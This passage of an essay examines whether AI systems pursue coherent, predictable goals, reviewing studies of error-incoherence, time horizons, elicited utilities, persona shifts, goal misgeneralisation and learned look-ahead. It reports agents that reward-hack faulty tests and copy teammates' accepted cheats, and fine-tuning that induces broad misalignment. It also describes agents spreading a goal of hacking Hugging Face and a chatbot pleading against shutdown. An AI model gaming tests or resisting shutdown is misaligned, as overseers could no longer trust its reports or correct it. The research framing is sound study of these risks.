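The manager and the engineer compete when they predict the same turn. If the manager gives a left turn a probability of 10 per cent and the engineer, who knows that the battery is low, gives it 99 per cent, the manager should adopt the engineer's forecast. They don't compete when the manager predicts whether a trip will reach the loading bay and the engineer predicts which way the robot will turn at the third junction. Both can then be right, and we can't infer anything about one record from the description length of the other.

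The manager and the engineer don't have to choose between their models, even when they predict the same turns. Suppose they keep the goal and add only that the left wheel sticks when the battery is low, for another 60 bits. If this mixed description predicts 97 per cent of the turns, it takes 304 bits for 1,000 turns, compared with 519 for the goal alone and 681 for the full mechanism. It stays the shortest of the three until about turn 4,300. The mixed description resembles Stich's soft line, in which a forecaster attributes a goal together with a list of defects, and it belongs to neither the manager's level nor the engineer's. An observer limited to the vocabulary of one level would miss the best description of the first few thousand turns, because it includes both the robot's goal and the fault in its wheel.

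## At what level do language models behave coherently?

The warehouse robot's manager and engineer could test their descriptions by sending the robot on the same trip many times. Researchers can do this more easily with a language model, because they can erase the conversation and start again. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on a second attempt even though the model hasn't changed. But a model that contradicts itself between attempts may still have stable preferences on average, and it may reliably finish a long job in a different way each time.

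### Thirty answers to one question

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions:

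error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

A model that makes exactly the same mistakes every time scores 0. A model whose mistakes all come from variation between attempts scores 1.

The calculation is simplest for programming tasks, where automatic tests check whether the code works. Suppose two models each pass seven of ten tests on average. One fails the same three tests on every attempt, so its error is all bias and it scores 0. The other passes each test on 70 per cent of its attempts. For each test, its bias² is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it scores 0.21/0.30 = 0.7.

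In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all of which are now several generations old. The tasks included science questions (from the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. They normally collected at least 30 attempts at each.

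The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt when asked an open-ended question about being disconnected.

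Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks did better overall, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

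Averaging several attempts lowers error-incoherence. When o4-mini answered the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.21, averaging 32 attempts cuts error-incoherence from 70 per cent to about 7 per cent. But an agent acting in the world can seldom average its attempts, because the first may have effects it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

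### A darts player with an unsteady hand

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. They may be right about the inconsistency, but a system can fail inconsistently and still have a goal. A darts player whose unsteady hand scatters throws evenly around the bullseye has an error-incoherence of 1 but is still aiming at the bullseye. A player whose darts all land two centimetres to the left of it has an error-incoherence of 0, and may be aiming there or may just have a bad grip.

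Bias also depends on the target the experimenter chooses. Suppose a programmer paid by the hour puts a different bug into the code each day to make the job last. An experimenter who records which tests the code fails will find mostly variance, though recording how long the job takes would reveal a consistent aim. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined right answers because they needed a target to measure bias against. They expect bias to dominate in more capable systems if developers train those systems towards a badly specified goal.

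RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agrees in a reply that the word "coherence" caused confusion, and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher adds that the team didn't study how few errors models make, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence" where RobertM quotes it as using "incoherence".

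*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a further problem with the version of the score used for multiple-choice questions. That version combines the attempts in a way that gives nearly all the weight to the commonest answer. If a share m of the attempts gives the commonest answer and a share q gives the right one, the score for a single question is roughly

(1 − m) / (1 − q).

| Attempts giving the right answer | Attempts giving one wrong answer | Approximate error-incoherence |
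|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 |

A model that slips once in a hundred attempts therefore gets the same score on that question as one that slips forty times. The rare slip counts for less in the score for a whole benchmark, because Hägele and colleagues sum the variance and the error separately across questions before dividing. They also found similar patterns with two other ways of splitting the error. Still, a high score may mean only that a model usually gets the answer right.

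The finding about long reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the extra variance comes from the questions and would appear whichever model answered them. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the hot mess paper, calls the link between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust", which may well be true of the correlation but doesn't establish its cause.

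### Do newer models fail at random?

Later tests of agents found plenty of variation between attempts, but also many failures that recurred on every attempt. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, over repeated runs of 50 tasks, outcomes varied on 18 per cent of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-Sol and 46 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet. In a separate set of runs on the 87 tasks from which those 50 came, Sonnet's outcomes varied on only 25 per cent, so estimates of a model's variability can differ considerably.

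*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares ordinary tasks with versions containing added hazards. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks solved 93 per cent of them, but only 46 per cent of the hazardous versions. Thirteen models attempted each task four times, and each model's drop in performance came more from tasks it could no longer solve on any attempt than from tasks it solved only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 per cent of the ordinary tasks on a single attempt, but only 44 per cent of the hazardous versions with four attempts at each.

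Errors also cluster within a task. *CLASHarness* (2026) scored 15 models on computer tasks with several checks each. The models tended to pass every check or fail at least four, and failed one to three less often than they would if their errors were independent. This suggests that when they failed four or more, they had misunderstood the whole task.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that took nearly the same steps each time were usually right, except on the hardest questions. On those, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were marked wrong, and most of these seem to have been real mistakes rather than marking errors.

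None of these studies repeats the measurements of Hägele and colleagues, so they don't refute the link with length, but they do make it risky to assume that capable models will mostly fail at random. However, a model that fails the same way every time may lack an ability, like the darts player with the bad grip, so consistent failure isn't evidence of a wrong goal.

A model may also be consistent in one respect and not in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents choose similar kinds of action each time they attempt a task, but vary their order. An observer who listed the actions in sequence would see much less consistency than one who only counted how often each kind occurred.

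### A day's work

The order of an agent's steps need not matter if the job gets done. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining the job. It will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. To succeed half the time, it must cut the risk to about 0.14 per cent per step, or notice its mistakes and repair them. Success on long tasks is therefore evidence that the agent's steps work together towards an outcome, even if they differ between attempts.

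METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this kind of success with a "time horizon". The method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to estimate how long a human expert takes over each task and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

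where h is the time horizon and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

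*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 minutes to 30, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

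A time horizon doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks of a given length and always fails the rest has the same success rate, and so the same horizon, as one that solves each task half the time. Error-incoherence would distinguish these two models.

Models do less well on tasks whose outcomes are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November tests. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

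Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that everyday research at AI companies is also much harder for models than benchmarks suggest. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that in September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The exact ratio means little, because the tasks differ and one figure is extrapolated. But the gap is large enough to suggest that models pursue an outcome most consistently when somebody has defined it clearly.

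### A ranking built from forced choices

METR's tasks come with a goal attached. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that the prompt doesn't supply. They described two outcomes to a model, asked which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

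P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability, using the normal curve. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A model can therefore choose differently on different attempts and still have a stable underlying ranking.

As models became more capable, the fit improved and cyclic preferences became rarer. In the largest models, cycles appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes tested, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of them. Some of the rankings were ones that developers wouldn't want. GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others.

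Averaging over the two orders makes such a ranking easier to find. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it will choose each outcome half the time and be classed as indifferent between them. That seems reasonable for learning what the model values, since the order of the options shouldn't matter. But someone who wants to predict its answer to a single prompt needs to know the order, and can then do so perfectly.

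Other researchers found that the format of a question affects more than close calls. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed that the cultural values models seemed to express varied with the format. When they allowed a neutral answer to questions about the value of lives, most of the apparent preferences between nationalities gave way to neutral answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantially different answers to political questions when they could reply in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Paraphrasing the question could also change the answer.

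These results don't strictly contradict the forced choices, since a person who thinks all lives are equally valuable may still name one if given no alternative. But a utility function that predicts choices only between new pairs in the old format describes how the model responds to that format. To be evidence of a more general feature of the model, the function would also have to predict choices in other formats.

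### Network, character and conversation

Two answers contradict each other only if they come from the same agent. A trained network is a fixed set of numbers, and one network may take part in millions of conversations at once. It argues for a tax in some of them and against the same tax in others, because users ask it to. We wouldn't call this a contradiction in a debating coach, but arguing both sides does make it harder to say which opinions belong to the network.

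Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a language model as playing characters. They give the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player normally chooses an object at the start and the other tries to guess it. A model in the first role need not have chosen anything. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with all its earlier replies. Its answers are then coherent within each version of the conversation but not across versions. On this view, a chatbot that begs not to be switched off is playing a character that wants to survive, though the chatbot could still do harm if it had the means to act on that wish.

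The distinction matters less if a network nearly always plays the same character, and developers train their models to play a helpful assistant. But training can also change the character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as cars, made it give harmful answers in many others. The researchers traced much of the change to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters. Saying that the model now plays a different sort of character therefore describes more of its new behaviour than saying that it gives bad advice about cars.

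A trained character may also be more stable in some conversations than in others. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026), models generally stayed in the assistant character when they helped with programming, but tended to drift from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The character is therefore a better guide to how a model will behave in work tasks such as programming than in a long conversation about its feelings.

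David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what a user is talking to. The network seems too broad, because it appears to have different beliefs and desires in different conversations. The hardware doesn't match the conversation either, since a company may spread one conversation across several machines, each of which handles many conversations. Chalmers favours something closer to the conversation itself, a thread that carries its context from one reply to the next. Following Dennett's method, he says a system has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs and desires. He is more cautious than Dennett in leaving open whether it has real ones.

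### A cheat in the shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment relevant to whether an inclination belongs to the network or to the conversation. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty and every correct solution failed it. He instructed them not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

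Vaid showed some agents a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, then gave them a new problem without any teammates' work. When the same conversation continued, 70 per cent of them cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The network was the same in every case, so most of the added inclination to cheat belonged to the conversation, and little passed to the next agent through the notes.

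These experiments were part of a series of 17, mostly about teams. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's previous submissions, 94 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. A sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, even without an example to copy.

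The agents' behaviour was inconsistent if their goal was to follow the written rule, but it looks more consistent if they were trying to do whatever the people or systems in charge would accept. That goal explains why copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent when the agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. It also fits the effect of warnings from honest teammates when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

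But most agents still copied a cheat after the audit reversed it, which an agent that cared only about acceptance should not have done. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat may show agents how to pass the faulty test as well as signal that cheating is permitted, since it was the only code they had seen pass. Assuming that agents both want acceptance and tend to copy working code predicts the results better than assuming either alone.

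Not all language models show the pattern. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and nobody labelled any work as accepted. Vaid planted one agent in each network that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Some of the spread may have come from seeing honest work fail, since in a separate experiment 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

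These networks don't seem to have had goals of their own. An observer could predict much of the cheating from what each agent's neighbours had done, whereas attributing a wish to cheat to the whole network would have led to the wrong prediction for the second problem. A group of agents that shared a goal and kept working towards it would be different. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not from a human. If agents like these take over one another's unfinished work, an observer may predict the group's next actions better from the goal than from the history of any single conversation, because stopping one agent would not stop the attack.

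## Does a goal found at one level predict behaviour in new situations?

An observer who expects the attack to continue after one agent has stopped is using a goal to predict something that hasn't happened yet. Rohin Shah doubts that Dennett's theory can support such predictions once circumstances change. People who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe usually claim that a system will do something in the world that it never did in testing, because it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means being predictable from the intentional stance, then to say that a system has a goal is only to say that the stance has predicted its behaviour so far. None of that behaviour was catastrophic, so Shah asks why anyone should expect the stance to predict a catastrophe. He thinks the reason must come from somewhere else, such as how the system works inside or what kinds of solution its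 training favours.

Dennett's definition can be saved if a description in terms of goals counts as good only when it also holds in new situations. But an observer still needs a reason to think that a particular description will hold, and the best reasons usually concern the mechanism. If a steel ball on a table keeps rolling around obstacles to a red mark, an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it wants to reach the mark. Someone who looks under the table and finds a person with a magnet can also predict that the ball will stop doing this when the person goes home.

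When we predict what people will do, we rely on the mechanism behind their behaviour, though we hardly notice it. We expect a friend who has never been in a fire to run out of a burning building, partly because other people do and the friend's brain works much like theirs. For an AI system trained in a new way, there may be no similar systems whose behaviour we could use as a guide.

### A coin at the end of the level

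A goal attributed to a system can fit everything it has done so far and still fail to predict what it does in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" predicted the same moves throughout training, so no record of those levels, however long, could have shown which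 was right.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test that added a baseline, a program that only moved right and jumped at random. The trained agent picked up the coin in 59 per cent of levels and the baseline in 55.5 per cent, so most of the coins the agent collected were probably just in its way.

Running right in CoinRun may be a reflex and not a goal. Langosco and colleagues didn't test this in CoinRun itself, but they did examine the distinction in a simple grid, using the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues devised. One policy kept going to the square where the target used to be. Its path took 14.1 nats to describe as the pursuit of a goal and 30 as a mechanical rule. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started from a different square. Its path took 72 nats as a goal and 69 as a rule. The comparison can therefore distinguish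 a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that moves aimlessly. But it couldn't have revealed the wrong goal before the target moved, because the path to the target and the path to its usual square were then the same.

The failure depends heavily on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of those levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins in the rest of the level too.

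Training can still produce the wrong goal when 2 per cent of levels distinguish it from the right one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1 per cent of levels, and each level is worth at most one point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that is only roughly optimal may never correct such a small loss. In two of their three games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals.

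The researchers also tried choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese has moved, so training gives it more of those levels. An ideal version of this method provably removes the problem. In practice, the most advanced version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but the researchers had to supply the best possible score for each level. When the method estimated that score instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game.

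Trained agents are therefore not bound to repeat the CoinRun failure. But to prevent it, developers have to produce situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, and reward the right behaviour in them. They can easily move a piece of cheese in a simulator, but Shah is concerned about situations that they may not think of or can't safely stage.

### What past behaviour can rule out

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what the system will do. Bellot and colleagues imagine an observer who knows much more than anyone does in practice. The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent always does what it believes is best, and it knows exactly what its actions lead to in the conditions where the observer has watched it. The observer then asks whether there is any action the agent will certainly not take in new conditions.

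In their medical example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. At first, forty per cent of patients have normal blood pressure, and then a second drug gives it to everyone. The table shows how often each treatment works according to two models of the world that the system might have learned.

| | Before the second drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
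|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The models make the same predictions for patients whose blood pressure was already normal. They make different predictions about how the other patients will respond to treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, but a system with the first will choose A and a system with the second will choose B.

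To rule out B, the observer has to show that A would do better even on the least favourable assumption, which is that A fails and B works for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes. In this simple case, the condition is

P(A works and pressure was normal) > P(B works and pressure was normal) + P(pressure was not normal).

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out B. Now suppose that 90 per cent of patients had normal blood pressure to begin with, and that A worked for all of them and B worked for half of them. The left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer could be certain that the system would not choose B. How much the observer can infer from past behaviour therefore depends on how far the new conditions overlap with the old ones.

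Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour doesn't rule out any behaviour in a new situation if we know only that some part of the world has changed, but not how. The same is true if the system may have a goal of its own and nothing connects it to the recorded goal. A close statistical connection between the two, like that between the coin and the right-hand end, helps somewhat. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the possibilities.

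These are worst-case results, because they count every model that fits the data, however contrived. A forecaster who considers simple models more likely could often predict well where this observer can't be certain. But those predictions rely on an assumption about what such systems tend to learn, and Shah's complaint was that the intentional stance doesn't provide one.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

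It would help to know which model of the world a system has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices reveal such a model if it is good enough at carrying out instructions with many steps. Suppose it can follow any sequence of up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

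√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30 per cent of the time. An experimenter tells it to push the door 100 times, aiming for either at most k openings or more than k, and to show at the start which goal it has chosen. A competent robot will aim for more than k when k is small and switch when k passes about 30. The experimenter can therefore estimate the door's probability of opening by varying k and noting where the robot switches. With sequences of about 100 steps and a δ of 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 7 percentage points.

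An agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simpler version of their method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The original theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption.

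The model in the theorem is recovered from the agent's choices, not from an inner part that the agent consults. A lookup table like Block's that listed the best action for every instruction and history would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan.

The model also covers only the world in which the agent is competent. An agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with a changed world than to pursue new goals in the same one. If a light and a buzzer always come on together, an agent can plan well without knowing which triggers the other, but it needs to know once someone cuts the wire between them. Because the experimenter supplies the goals, the theorem also doesn't show what an agent would pursue without instructions.

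### Chess moves that haven't happened yet

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it plans. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The engine normally searches through possible continuations, but they removed the search and kept only the network, which processes a position once and proposes a move. Like AlphaGo's policy network, it appeared to play to win without planning.

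The researchers selected 22,500 hard puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. A simple decoder used the network's internal activity to predict where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply, and was right 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of decoder was right 15 per cent of the time on a network with random weights.

A decoder can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity. They altered each position slightly so that a different move became best, then copied the activity for one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the activity for the square of the future move had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first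 move, even the largest effect would on average have cut it only to about 37 per cent.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the look-ahead extends to the player's third move and, more faintly, the fourth. The network also seems to consider alternatives, since disturbing the squares of one line of play often made it switch to another. The mechanism varied with the type of position. One component mattered a great deal when the opponent was about to capture the piece that had just moved, and much less otherwise. Cruz could also decode the opponent's replies from the network's activity, but interfering with that activity gave no clear evidence that the network used them directly.

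Similarly, Bush and colleagues (2025) reported that a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, had learned to plan although nobody had built planning into it.

Look-ahead is the sort of mechanism that Shah's objection requires. A network that works out where its moves lead should cope with an unfamiliar position better than one that only recognises familiar patterns. The chess evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they seemed to need calculation, so the network may rely on pattern recognition in ordinary positions. But even perfect look-ahead would only give a reason to expect skill. Under reversed rules, the network would presumably keep playing for checkmate, as AlphaGo's would for territory, and its skill at doing so would make it lose.

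### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues tested how well the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids and what goal it was pursuing. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square every time. An observer could say that it wanted the goal square and used the key as a means, or that it also had a liking for keys. Removing the door separates these explanations, because the key is then useless. With the door removed, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

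In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal square, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The 75 per cent figure overstates this attraction. Without the door, 97 per cent of the model's moves were right and it reached the goal in 99 per cent of attempts, so it made few wrong moves. Even a random wrong move would often have brought it closer to the key. The grid with two routes provides better evidence, since a model with no attraction to the key should have passed it about half the time.

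Langosco and colleagues had found a much stronger attraction to keys in a small network that earned points only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless. GPT-OSS-20B mostly treated the key as a means to an end, so "it wants to reach the goal square" was still a good description when there was no door. Adding a weak attraction to keys to that description would have predicted its behaviour even better.

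The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from the model's activity may show what it believed about a grid, and they explain some of its wrong turns. The researchers also looked for plans, using a second decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Reasoning made the first few moves easier to decode but the longer plan harder. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell, from about 75 per cent to 60 per cent. The researchers think reasoning shifts what the model's activity represents from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

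Before the model began reasoning, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because paths often run straight. If each move repeats the previous one 60 per cent of the time, a decoder that read only the first move, with 42 per cent accuracy, and predicted that the model would keep going the same way would get all five right in 0.42 × 0.6⁴, or about 5 per cent of cases. Larger decoders did no better overall, so the decoder probably wasn't solving the maze itself, but much of what it found may be the first move rather than a plan.

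It is also unclear whether the model uses what the decoders found. Editing a single layer did not change its moves, and editing all the layers at once changed them only when the edit was made at the text of the map or just before the model answered. The first of these edits is close to showing the model a different map, and the second is close to overwriting its decision, so neither identifies a particular representation that guides the model through the grid.

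### Looking for the goal itself

A search for a goal inside a system may fail because the goal isn't in any one place. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that different mechanisms can serve the same goal, even within one system. The chess network, for example, relies on different components in different kinds of position. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that only looks for something yellow will reliably find cheese as long as nothing else nearby is yellow.

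Langosco and colleagues trained an agent much like this mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of the cases they counted. During training, the agent did not need to distinguish the goal of reaching lines from the goal of reaching yellow things, so there may have been nothing inside it that made lines the goal.

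Real mice may not need to represent a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) in which mice tracked their progress through a task without having to represent its end explicitly. Similarly, the chess program tended to bring its queen out early, though no line of its code specified this. Goal descriptions can predict the behaviour of such systems well in familiar conditions. To know whether a description will still predict behaviour when conditions change, an observer has to know which underlying mechanisms the change will disrupt.

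The CoinRun agent did have a part that seemed to contain its goal: the critic, which estimated the coming reward. Its estimates rose towards the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. An engineer who showed the critic pictures with and without a coin could have predicted that the agent would ignore a coin in the wrong place, but would probably also have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall at the end, where the estimate was highest. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, because the part that chose its moves had learned only to keep going right.
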